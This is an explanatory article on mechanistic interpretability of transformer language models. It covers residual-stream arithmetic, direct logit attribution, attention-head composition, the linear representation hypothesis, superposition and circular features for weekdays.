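# Features as directions and circuits as subgraphs in language models: induction heads, indirect object identification and refusal

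## How a transformer computes: a running sum that heads and MLPs write to

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. For a language model, the aim is to identify which internal parts produce the output when the model repeats a phrase from earlier in a text, picks the right name to end a sentence or refuses a request, and to find evidence that those parts are responsible.

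Researchers have studied three such behaviours in unusual detail. Induction heads are components that continue a repeated sequence by finding an earlier occurrence of the current word and copying whatever followed it. Indirect object identification is the task of ending "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, does this largely through 26 components that *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) identified and sorted by role. Chat models refuse requests for help with something harmful, and much of this refusal appears to depend on a single direction in the space of the model's activations.

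Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace the wish to look inside networks back past the 1980s. The present programme starts with *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which made three claims that it called speculative, with evidence from the image classifier InceptionV1: features are the basic units of a network and correspond to directions, weights connect features into circuits that people can study, and similar features and circuits form in different networks. One example was a family of neurons that respond to curves at different angles. The team worked out a curve-detecting algorithm from the weights, then set the weights of a replacement by hand and got much the same responses. Language models needed a different treatment, because attention has no counterpart in a network like InceptionV1. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*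 (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), from the AI company Anthropic, developed one for transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs. It rewrote their arithmetic in an equivalent form that shows what each part contributes.

### From tokens to logits

A transformer language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Tokens are words or pieces of words, and GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of about 50,000. The prompt about Mary and John is 14 tokens long. The model replaces each token with its embedding, a vector of 768 numbers learned in training, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the text.

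A vector is a list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow. Most of what a transformer does with vectors uses the dot product, which multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. For example, the dot product of an activation $x = (2, 1)$ and a direction $d = (0.6, 0.8)$ is $2 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8 = 2$. Because $d$ has length 1, this is also the projection of $x$ onto $d$, the amount of $x$ that lies along $d$. Dividing the projection by the length of $x$, about 2.24, gives the cosine, 0.89. Doubling $x$ doubles the projection but doesn't change the cosine, so the projection measures how much of a direction is present, while the cosine measures only how well the two arrows line up. The vector $(4, -3)$ is orthogonal to $d$, meaning its projection onto $d$ is zero, so a component that reads only along $d$ would be unaffected by it.

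Each of the 14 positions carries its vector of 768 numbers through the whole network. Elhage and colleagues call this vector the residual stream. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, and each layer consists of 12 attention heads followed by one MLP, a feed-forward block. The heads move information between positions, and the MLP works within one position. Write $x_i^{l}$ for the stream at position $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^{l,h}$ for the output of head $h$ in that layer, and $m_i^{l}$ for the output of the MLP. The layer then does two additions:

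$$x_i' = x_i^{l-1} + \sum_h a_i^{l,h}, \qquad x_i^{l} = x_i' + m_i^{l}$$

No layer replaces the vector. Each one computes something from the current state and adds the result, so the state after the last layer $L$ is the embedding plus everything that any component has written at that position:

$$x_i^{L} = x_i^{0} + \sum_{l,h} a_i^{l,h} + \sum_{l} m_i^{l}$$

For GPT-2 small, constant bias terms aside, that is a sum of 157 vectors: one embedding, 144 head outputs and 12 MLP outputs.

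To predict the word after "to", the model takes the final state at that last position and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector $u_w$ for every token $w$ in the vocabulary. The dot product $u_w \cdot x^L$ is the token's raw score, called its logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each one and dividing by the total. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a single logit has no absolute meaning. Researchers therefore usually work with the logit difference, which is the logit of the right token minus that of a chosen wrong one. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on 100,000 sentences like the Mary-and-John example and found an average difference of 3.56 in favour of the right name. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

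A single residual stream remains the norm. *xHC* (2026) notes that it has stayed largely unchanged while other parts of language models advanced. The exception is a family of designs called hyper-connections, which run several streams in parallel and learn how to mix them. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) points out that most interpretability methods assume one stream and do not carry over directly to these designs. *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections* (Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov, 2026) found that one stream tends to dominate in trained models of this type, so they may differ less from single-stream models than their design suggests.

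### Reading off a component's direct push

Because the final state is a sum and the unembedding is linear, the logit for a word $w$ is also a sum, to which each component $c$ contributes $u_w \cdot c$. Its contribution to the difference between the Mary and John logits is $(u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}}) \cdot c$. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-Based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the general form of this calculation, called direct logit attribution. It extends an older method, the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to the whole stream partway through the network to show what the model would predict if it stopped there.

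Suppose the stream had two dimensions, with $u_{\text{Mary}} = (1, 2)$ and $u_{\text{John}} = (2, 0)$. A head that writes $(0.5, 1.5)$ adds 3.5 to the logit of "Mary" and 1 to that of "John", which favours "Mary" by 2.5. A second head that writes $(1, 0)$ adds 1 to the logit of "Mary" and 2 to that of "John", which favours "John" by 1. The two outputs sum to $(1.5, 1.5)$, which gives logits of 4.5 for "Mary" and 3 for "John". The difference of 1.5 is the sum of the two heads' separate effects, $2.5 - 1$.

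In a real model layer normalisation spoils some of this exactness. Before the unembedding, and before each head or MLP reads the stream, the model computes

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's entries, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned, and $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. Subtracting the mean is a linear step, and one can fold it, along with $\gamma$ and $\beta$, into the neighbouring matrices. Dividing by $\sigma$ is another matter, because $\sigma$ depends on everything in the stream at once. The usual remedy is to hold $\sigma$ at the value it took on the prompt in question. The contributions then still add up to the logit. What they no longer give is the change one would see if a component's output vanished, since its absence would alter $\sigma$ and so rescale all the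 rest.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured how much layer normalisation distorts direct logit attribution. They subtracted each head's output from the final state of GPT-2 small, recomputed the logit of the correct token, and compared the change with the direct logit attribution. Over 1,000 stretches of text, the two differed by 49% of the average size of the true effect. Fine-tuning the model to run without layer normalisation brought the discrepancy to zero. The resulting model had a loss of 3.08 on held-out web text, compared with 3.01 for a model fine-tuned in the same way with normalisation left in. Wang and colleagues ignored the final normalisation when they plotted how strongly heads push the output towards each name, because they had found that approximate corrections gave similar plots. These results suggest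 that direct logit attribution is better for identifying candidate heads than for measuring how much each one matters.

A more awkward problem arises when a later component cancels what an earlier one wrote. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) describes a clear case in a four-layer model, involving head 0.2 (layer 0, head 2, both counted from zero). Six of the eight heads in layer 2 wrote in the opposite direction to head 0.2 and together removed about 91% of its output. For the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", direct logit attribution still showed head 0.2 pushing towards "bottom" over "top". The apparent push stayed the same when the researchers fed the head 300 samples of unrelated text. The head was therefore contributing nothing specific to cupboards, and its output merely happened to line up with the vector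 for "bottom".

Direct logit attribution also misses all indirect effects. An early head may write nothing that directly favours "Mary" and still determine the answer, because a later head uses what it wrote. Tracing these effects requires examining how a head works internally.

### Inside an attention head

A head at position $i$ does two things that the mathematics keeps apart: it assigns a weight to each position up to and including its own, and it moves information from those positions in proportion to the weights. Four learned matrices do the work. $W_Q$ turns the stream at the current position into a query, $W_K$ turns the stream at each source position into a key, and $W_V$ turns the stream at each source position into a value. In GPT-2 small these are short vectors of 64 numbers. The dot product of query and key scores the match between two positions, softmax turns the scores into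 weights that add up to 1, and $W_O$ expands the weighted sum of the values back to 768 numbers. Elhage and colleagues observed that the matrices only ever act in pairs, as $W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top} W_K$ and $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$. Leaving normalisation aside, the whole head is then

$$A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_{j \le i}\!\left(\frac{x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{64}}\right), \qquad a_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

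The QK matrix determines where the head attends, and the OV matrix determines what it writes when it attends there. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes the OV matrix of a copying head as converting seeing a thing into saying it, so attention to "Mary" raises the logit of "Mary". Both matrices are 768 by 768 but have a rank of at most 64, so a head reads from and writes to only a small part of the stream, and two heads can easily use parts that do not overlap.

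The separation causes some of a model's mistakes. In a one-layer model, a single head may learn that "keep … in" often leads to "mind" and "keep … at" to "bay". The word "in" or "at" affects only how much attention the head gives to "keep". Attending to "keep" raises the scores of both "mind" and "bay", whether the current word is "in" or "at", so the head must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in their one-layer models.

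With more than one layer, heads can build on each other, because later heads read what earlier heads have added to the stream. An earlier head's output can affect a later head through its queries, keys or values. In query composition, the earlier head writes at the current position, which changes which keys the later head matches. In the Mary-and-John circuit, for example, one group of heads changes the queries of the heads that copy names, so that those heads attend less to "John". In key composition, the earlier head writes at a previous position, which changes how well that position matches the later head's query. Induction heads depend on key composition. Both kinds of composition change the later head's attention pattern.

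Value composition changes the information the later head moves without changing its attention pattern. The two heads then act as one "virtual" head, whose OV matrix is the product $W_{OV}^{2} W_{OV}^{1}$ and whose attention pattern is the product of the two patterns. Two heads that each attend one token back would together move information from two tokens back. The cancellation that Janiak and colleagues found also depends mostly on values. When they removed head 0.2's output from the values of the heads that erase it, 91% of that output remained in the residual stream after layer 2's attention step, compared with 12% in a normal run. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, virtual heads had little effect on the predictions, and the important composition was through keys. They expected virtual heads to matter more in larger models, where the number of possible pairs grows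 with the square of the number of layers.

### MLPs as sums of neurons

An MLP multiplies the stream by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function $g$ to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. Each of those intermediate numbers belongs to a neuron, and GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons in every layer. Written out neuron by neuron, with biases omitted, the block is one more sum:

$$m = \sum_{u} g(r_u \cdot x)\; w_u$$

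Neuron $u$ reads the stream along one direction, $r_u$, and writes along another, $w_u$. The function $g$ leaves large positive readings nearly unchanged and maps negative ones to roughly zero. If $r_u$ is the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ from the earlier example, the stream activation $(2, 1)$ gives a reading of 2, and the neuron adds about $2\,w_u$ to the stream. The stream activation $(4, -3)$ gives a reading of 0, so the neuron adds nothing. Direct logit attribution also applies to neurons, because a neuron's direct contribution to a token's logit is the neuron's activation times $w_u \cdot u_w$, where $u_w$ is again the token's unembedding vector.

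Newer models vary the MLP design. Barez and colleagues list gated MLPs, in which a neuron's activation is the product of two values read from the stream, and mixture-of-experts layers, which run only some of their neurons for each token. Both still add their output to the stream.

The function $g$ also makes MLPs hard to analyse. A head is a linear map when its attention weights are held fixed, so we can multiply its matrices with those of other heads. We can't do the same across an MLP because $g$ is nonlinear. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters and that they had made little progress in understanding them, mainly because they could rarely tell what a given neuron responded to.

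The equations single out individual neurons, because $g$ acts on each one separately, but they don't single out the 768 coordinates of the residual stream. If we rotated the stream, and rotated every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, every coordinate would hold a different number but the model's outputs would stay the same (layer normalisation aside). The equations therefore give no reason to look for meaning along those axes rather than along any other direction. However, Anthropic reported in 2023 that some coordinates in trained models behave differently from the rest, and provisionally attributed this to the optimiser used in training.

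## What it means for a feature to be a direction

Individual neurons are not reliable units for describing what a network represents. Some fit a simple description, like the curve detectors in InceptionV1, but many don't. Olah and colleagues described one neuron in the same network that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, so you can't tell from a high activation which of these is in the picture. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. In large language models, the residual stream has no neurons, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reported that neurons with one clear meaning seem to be rare in these models.

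A more flexible proposal is that a feature can lie along any direction in activation space. If feature $i$ has direction $d_i$ and is present with strength $f_i$, the activation is, up to a constant vector,

$$x = \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

A neuron with a single clear meaning is a special case in which $d_i$ points along one coordinate axis. The activation has to be linear in the strengths $f_i$, but the strengths themselves can be complicated functions of the text. For example, a model may need many layers to compute whether a sentence is sarcastic.

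There is no agreed definition of a feature. Elhage, Hume and their co-authors considered three. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which is too broad because it makes "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". The second counts only properties that people understand, but a network may use some that nobody has understood yet. They settled on the third, which counts properties that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, and admitted that this is slightly circular.

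Researchers expected features to be directions because of how networks compute. Attention heads and MLPs read the residual stream through dot products, so if a feature lies along a direction, a neuron in the next MLP can respond to it in a single step. The network would need extra layers to decode a feature stored in a non-linear code. This makes directions a convenient format, but it doesn't prove that training always produces them.

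The best direction for reading a feature may also differ from the direction along which the network writes it. Suppose a network writes "cat" along $(1, 0)$ and "happy" along $(0.6, 0.8)$. A text with "cat" at strength 2 and "happy" at strength 1 gives the activation $(2.6, 0.8)$. Projecting this onto the "cat" direction gives 2.6, which is too high because "happy" also has a component in that direction. The vector $(1, -0.75)$ is orthogonal to the "happy" direction, and its dot product with the activation is $2.6 - 0.6 = 2$, the correct strength of "cat". Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, use the same pair of features to make this point.

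### The linear representation hypothesis in its several versions

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks represent features as directions. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 11 new papers using the term in 2023 and 447 in 2025, and found that papers often use it in different senses. The strong version holds that all the features a network uses are directions, and the weak version that some are. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) states the strong version more cautiously, as applying to "all or the vast majority" of features, so a handful of exceptions wouldn't refute it.

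Lee and colleagues distinguish representation formation from representation use. Formation means that a linear readout can recover a feature from the activations, and use means that the feature affects what the rest of the network computes. A readout can recover a feature that has no effect on the rest of the network, so to show use, researchers have to change the activation and see whether the output changes accordingly.

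One counterexample refutes the strong version but not the weak one, because a defender of the weak version can always reply that it covers only some features, and not the one in question. Lee and colleagues conclude that the weak version, which most papers rely on, is hardly a scientific hypothesis. They add that evidence for it in one case doesn't transfer well to others. The gender direction that leads from "king" to "queen" may differ from one for gender bias in sentences about nurses, and a result for one model need not hold for its successor.

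One solid example is enough to make the weak version of the hypothesis true, so it isn't really in doubt. But it supports very little, because knowing that some features of GPT-2 are directions gives no assurance about a particular feature in another model. Dozens of the papers in the survey still cite the hypothesis to justify linear methods in cases where nobody has tested it.

The survey's remedy is to tie every claim to a model, a location $l$ in it, a feature and a dataset $D$. Write $x_l(t)$ for the activation at that location on text $t$, and $y(t)$ for the true value of the feature. The model linearly represents the feature there if some matrix $W$ and vector $b$ satisfy

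$$\mathbb{E}_{t \sim D}\big[\,\mathrm{loss}\big(W x_l(t) + b,\; y(t)\big)\big] \le \varepsilon$$

A linear readout must recover the feature with an average loss no greater than a tolerance $\varepsilon$. For a yes-or-no feature, the loss can be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the condition sets a minimum accuracy. The model also uses the representation if changing $x_l(t)$ in a specified way, such as by adding a vector, alters the output as a real change in the feature would.

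### Evidence from word vectors and Othello boards

The best-known early evidence came from word vectors, which predate transformers. In 2013 Mikolov and others found that "king" minus "queen" is roughly equal to "man" minus "woman", as if a single displacement separated male words from female ones. Researchers can test for such displacements with analogies of the form "*a* is to *b* as *c* is to …". They compute the vector for *b* minus *a* plus *c* and choose the word whose vector has the highest cosine with the result. According to the survey, GloVe word vectors scored 75% on one such test and under 30% on a larger one called BATS. Many relations were not encoded as constant displacements, and the first test happened to over-represent those that were.

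The board game Othello is a more thorough test, because the true value of every feature is known. Two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board, and a disc or row of discs caught between two of the opponent's changes colour. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced OthelloGPT, a transformer trained only to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. The model has eight layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers, and its training data included no picture of the board. The researchers trained probes, which are small classifiers, to report from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Non-linear probes worked well but linear ones worked poorly, which looked like evidence against the linear representation hypothesis.

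In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead asked whether each disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). The accuracies below are the lowest and highest across the model's layers.

| Probe | Labels | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
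| Non-linear | black, white, empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

Always guessing each square's most common state at that point in the game gives 61.8% accuracy, so the linear probe for colour was barely better than guessing in the earliest layer. The choice of labels matters because converting "mine" and "yours" into black and white requires multiplication. Let $s$ be $+1$ for a disc that is mine and $-1$ for one that is yours, and let $p$ be $+1$ when black is to move and $-1$ when white is. A disc is black exactly when $s \times p = +1$. A linear probe can add $s$ and $p$ but can't multiply them, so it can't recover colour even if the model stores both perfectly. It could still recognise empty squares. Since roughly half the squares are empty on average over a game, a probe that identified those and guessed the colour of the rest would score about 75%,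 the level at which the linear probe's accuracy stopped improving.

The results so far are evidence that the model forms these directions. To test whether it also uses them, Nanda and colleagues took 1,000 partial games and, for each, chose a board that differed in the colour of one disc. They added the matching "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream at each layer and compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Adding the direction reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. An earlier method, which adjusted the activations by repeated optimisation against a non-linear probe, left 0.12. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

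*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same accuracies for mine-or-yours probes, from 90.8% to 99.5%. The non-linear results need more caution. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports that the original non-linear probes had an error of 1.7% on the trained model and 26.2% on a model with random weights. The probes were therefore powerful enough to get about 74% of the squares right from a network that had learned nothing, so they must have computed part of the board state themselves. The linear probes of Nanda and colleagues scored at most 37% on a network with random weights.

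Late in the game, OthelloGPT often finds the correct set of legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board becomes readable, which suggests that it also has a shortcut that doesn't need the full board. Its representation of the board still has an effect at that stage. Changing that representation in 1,000 late positions left an average of only 0.11 errors, compared with 1.99 when the researchers changed nothing.

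Nanda and colleagues were justified in redefining the features as "mine" and "yours" because these describe the game more simply, since the rules for a legal move treat both colours alike, and because they predicted what would happen when the researchers changed the activations. Without such support, redefining features to rescue the hypothesis could make it empty, since some redescription could make almost any code linear. Nanda and colleagues raise this problem themselves with an example from physics. If a neuron in a model of gravity held the square of the distance between two objects, one could call it a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance.

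### The causal inner product and the last layer

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) made the most influential attempt to formalise the hypothesis mathematically. According to Lee and colleagues' summary, they start from pairs of words that differ in one concept, such as "king" and "queen", and distinguish three possible meanings of a linear representation of that concept. The differences between the words in each pair could all lie in one shared subspace, a linear probe could measure the concept, or adding a vector to the activation could change the concept in the output.

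At the end of the network, measurement follows directly from the softmax, because a logit difference is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities. With $x$ as the final state,

$$\log \frac{P(\text{queen})}{P(\text{king})} = x \cdot (u_{\text{queen}} - u_{\text{king}})$$

The difference between the two unembedding vectors is therefore a direction for reading out gender. A vector that changes gender when added to $x$ must raise the dot product of $x$ with this direction without affecting unrelated choices, such as the choice between an English word and its French translation. As in the cat-and-happy example, the vectors for reading and changing a concept will usually point in different directions.

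Park and others showed that a suitable choice of coordinates brings the two together. Take any invertible matrix $A$ and any fixed vector $u_0$. As *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out, replacing every unembedding vector $u_w$ with $A(u_w - u_0)$, and the final state $x$ with $A^{-\top}x$, leaves the model's predictions untouched, because

$$\big(A^{-\top}x\big) \cdot A(u_w - u_0) = x \cdot u_w - x \cdot u_0$$

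and the last term is the same for every word, so the softmax removes it. The angles between unembedding vectors, however, do change. A matrix that keeps $(1, 0)$ fixed and moves $(1, 1)$ to $(0, 1)$ turns an angle of 45 degrees into a right angle. The outputs alone therefore can't settle which angles are the meaningful ones. Park and others propose coordinates in which concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, are orthogonal. The dot product in these coordinates is their causal inner product, and with it the measuring vector and the changing vector for a concept coincide.

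Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that vectors added to activations and vectors that read from them transform differently when the coordinates change. If a matrix $A$ transforms the activations, an added vector $v$ becomes $Av$, while a reading vector $w$ becomes $A^{-\top}w$. Both are stored as the same kind of list, but the cosine between them depends on the coordinates. A high cosine between a probe and a steering vector is therefore weaker evidence that they capture the same feature than it may seem.

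In Llama 2 7B, Park and others found linear representations of gender, plurals, translation and the link between countries and capitals, but not of the relation between parts and wholes. Concepts that can vary independently were also nearly orthogonal, as the theory requires. Later work weakened that second finding by showing that random concepts are nearly orthogonal too, because the space has so many dimensions.

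The larger limitation is that the derivation applies only to the last layer, because it needs the unembedding to come immediately after $x$. At any earlier point, there are more heads and MLPs in between. Lee and colleagues observe that, at every layer, adding $\alpha v$ to an activation raises its dot product with $v$ by $\alpha \lVert v \rVert^2$. But this is arithmetic about the reading, and it doesn't guarantee that the output will change as intended. The experimental evidence is usually strongest in the middle of the network. One study of six behaviours, including truthfulness and refusal, found that linear readouts and steering both worked best at layer 15 of 28. The survey lists this mismatch between theory and experiment as an open problem.

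Merullo and others (2025) studied when linear structure appears, using facts that link a subject to an object, such as a country to its capital, in GPT-J and OLMo 7B. They counted a relation as linear if one matrix and one constant vector turn the model's internal state for each subject into its state for the matching object. Relations whose subjects and objects often occur together in the training data, like country and capital, tended to pass this test, while relations with low co-occurrence, like company and chief executive, failed. Earlier work had found the same contrast in models that had learned both relations well, so a model may learn a relation well without storing it linearly. The result is a correlation, and whether frequency is the cause remains open.

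### Superposition: more features than dimensions

A space with 768 dimensions has room for only 768 mutually orthogonal directions, and text surely has more properties worth tracking than that. The superposition hypothesis is that networks store the extra features along directions that are not quite orthogonal, so the features interfere with each other somewhat.

Elhage, Hume and their co-authors demonstrated this in networks small enough to understand completely. Each network receives a list of feature strengths $f_1, \dots, f_m$, squeezes them into a vector with fewer dimensions, and tries to recover the list:

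$$x = \sum_i f_i\, d_i, \qquad \hat f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(d_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training adjusts the directions $d_i$ and the biases $b_i$ to make the recovered strengths match the originals. Each feature is zero with a fixed probability, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

Consider three features in a plane, with unit vectors 120 degrees apart:

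$$d_1 = (1, 0), \quad d_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \quad d_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

Any two of them have a cosine of $-0.5$. If only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, the activation is $(1, 0)$ and the three dot products are $1$, $-0.5$ and $-0.5$. The threshold sets the two negative dot products to zero, so the network recovers all three feature strengths exactly from two numbers. If features 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1, the activation is $(0.5, 0.87)$ and the dot products are $0.5$, $0.5$ and $-1$. The network identifies the right two features but halves their strengths. If all three are present at strength 1, the vectors cancel to zero and the network can't recover any of the features.

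How well this arrangement works depends on how often features occur together. With three independent features, two or more occur together in only 2.8% of inputs if each is present in 10% of inputs, but in 50% if each is present in half.

The threshold is just as important. For a network without one, Elhage and colleagues give a loss that, for equally important features, reduces to $(1 - \lVert d_i \rVert^2)^2$ for each feature not fully represented, plus $(d_i \cdot d_j)^2$ for every ordered pair that interferes. Dropping one of three features and storing the other two at right angles gives a loss of 1. Keeping all three at 120 degrees gives $6 \times 0.25 = 1.5$, and shortening the vectors to the best length only lowers this to 1, so superposition doesn't improve on dropping a feature in a linear network. With a threshold, negative interference adds nothing to the loss as long as only one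 feature is active.

As expected, a network with five features of differing importance and two dimensions, trained on dense data, stored the two most important features at right angles and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Neighbouring vectors in a pentagon have a cosine of about 0.31, so a threshold at zero doesn't remove the interference between them. The network learned a negative bias to remove this interference, and longer vectors to offset what the bias subtracts from the correct reading.

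The switch between arrangements was abrupt. With two features and one dimension, the simplest case, the best solution jumps from ignoring a feature to superposition, or from superposition to giving that feature the whole dimension, as sparsity and importance change. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies similar transitions when all features are equally important. It distinguishes a partial regime, in which directions overlap but the network still does not represent some features, from a full regime, in which it represents them all.

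In the toy networks, the geometry depended on which features occurred together. Features that always occurred together ended up at right angles when there was room, and side by side when there wasn't. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions. Superposition could also explain polysemantic neurons. If an MLP represents more features than it has neurons, the feature directions can't each line up with a different neuron, so some neurons must respond to several features. The toy networks did form such neurons. But the experimenters chose the features and their sparsity in advance, whereas nobody has a list of the true features of a language model. The team said it was very unclear how far the results extend to real networks.

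### How many features a layer can hold

In a space with many dimensions, random directions are usually nearly orthogonal. Two random directions in 768 dimensions have a typical cosine of $1/\sqrt{768}$, or about 0.036. Garg and colleagues prove a bound which implies that, if 100,000 random directions are drawn in that space, there is at least an even chance that no two have a cosine above 0.25.

The interference grows with the number of features active at once. Each active feature shifts the reading of any other by about 0.036 times its own strength. If 100 features are active at strength 1 and their shifts have random signs, the shifts mostly cancel and the typical error is $\sqrt{100} \times 0.036 = 0.36$. If the signs all agree, 28 features are enough to produce an error of 1, which is as large as the reading of a feature active at strength 1.

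Garg and colleagues turned this trade-off into a theorem in February 2026. They assume that the activation is exactly the sum of feature strengths times directions, that at most $k$ of the $m$ features are non-zero in any input, and that strengths lie between $-1$ and $1$. They then ask how many dimensions $n$ the activation needs if a linear readout must recover every feature to within $\varepsilon$ on every such input. For a fixed $\varepsilon$ that isn't extremely small, the answer lies between

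$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac{m}{k} \qquad\text{and}\qquad k^2 \log m$$

up to constant factors. Squaring the number of features only about doubles the upper figure, so a layer can hold exponentially many features relative to its size. Doubling the number that are active at once quadruples it.

The upper bound comes from random directions. If every cosine is below $\varepsilon/k$, then $k$ active features can't disturb a reading by more than $\varepsilon$, and random directions achieve this once $n$ is around $(k^2/\varepsilon^2)\log m$. The proof of the lower bound uses a table of the dot products between all reading vectors and all writing vectors. The diagonal entries must be close to 1, because each feature's reading has to detect that feature when it is present, and the rank of the table is at most $n$. By a known result, such a table must have a large entry off the diagonal if $n$ is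 small, and this also holds for any large enough subset of the features. A counting argument then shows that at least $2k$ features noticeably disturb the reading of some other feature. At least $k$ of them push that reading in the same direction, and an input with exactly those features present makes the error too large.

If the decoder can be nonlinear, about $k \log(m/k)$ dimensions are enough, by a classical result called compressed sensing. The hypothesis thus contains two claims that researchers tend to conflate. The weaker claim is that activations are sums of feature directions. The stronger claim is that each feature can also be read back out with a dot product, which requires roughly $k$ times as many dimensions. Adding a threshold to the readout doesn't substantially lower this requirement. A threshold helped in the triangle example because only one feature was active.

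These figures cover the worst case and don't describe what training produces. For 100,000 features with ten active at a time and a tolerance of 0.5, the formula for random directions gives about 19,000 dimensions, far more than the 768 in GPT-2 small. Yet in 768 dimensions, nine other active features typically cause an error of only about 0.11. A model that works well enough despite large errors on rare inputs could therefore store far more features than the guarantee allows.

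### Circles, spirals and magnitudes

The best-studied exceptions to the strong version are days of the week and months of the year. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent each in calendar order around its own circle. They located the circles by grouping similar directions from a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many candidate features.

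A feature that looks two-dimensional may really be two separate features. Latitude and longitude, for example, vary more or less independently, so they could be two directions. Dog breeds exclude each other, so each could have its own direction. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it in either of these ways, and the weekday circle scored highly on their approximate measures of irreducibility. No single direction can represent the circle. Neighbouring days are about 51 degrees apart, so projecting the circle onto the Monday axis gives Tuesday and Sunday the same value, 0.62.

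They also tested whether models use the circles to calculate. Given prompts like "Two days from Monday is", Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. They then moved the activation's point on the circle to another day's position and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In the early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as copying in the entire activation from a prompt about the other day. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it got only 8 of the 49 weekday questions right, so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it.

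These results refute the claim that every feature is a single direction, but the representation may still be linear in a broader sense, because a circle lies in a plane, which is a linear subspace. Two dot products give the cosine and sine of the day's angle, which satisfies the survey's definition if the feature's value is a pair of numbers. Engels and colleagues accept this point. They still treat activations as sparse sums, but let each term be a point in a small subspace instead of a multiple of one direction.

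Researchers also disagree about what the positions between the days mean. Engels and colleagues saw "very early" and "very late" shift a day towards its neighbours, as if the circle tracked time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim retested this in *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026), mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved the activation around the circle at an early layer, the model's behaviour changed little near each day and quickly in between. Stating a clock time shifted a day by at most 6.3 degrees, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. In prompts that called for an hour, moving the activation halfway towards the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it equally far along a direction outside the weekday plane changed the prediction by one to two hours.

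Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie around a circle. Even when a prompt was ambiguous between two days, the activation moved inwards along the line from the centre to one of them instead of settling between the two. This weakens the view that the circle represents time continuously, but the seven days still lie in one plane. Other 2026 work they cite shows that correlations in the training data can produce circular arrangements, and that a model may have a circle for a cyclic concept without using it for the calculation.

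Numbers have a related structure. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B place the numbers in addition problems along a spiral. The spiral combines a straight axis, along which position increases with the number, and a circular part that repeats at regular intervals. Anthropic's 2025 study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line of text found that the model represents the number of characters so far in the line as a position along a curve in a few dimensions. The curve's bends help keep different counts apart without making the vectors very long. Like the circles, both findings refute the claim that each feature has one direction, but they are compatible with features in small linear subspaces.

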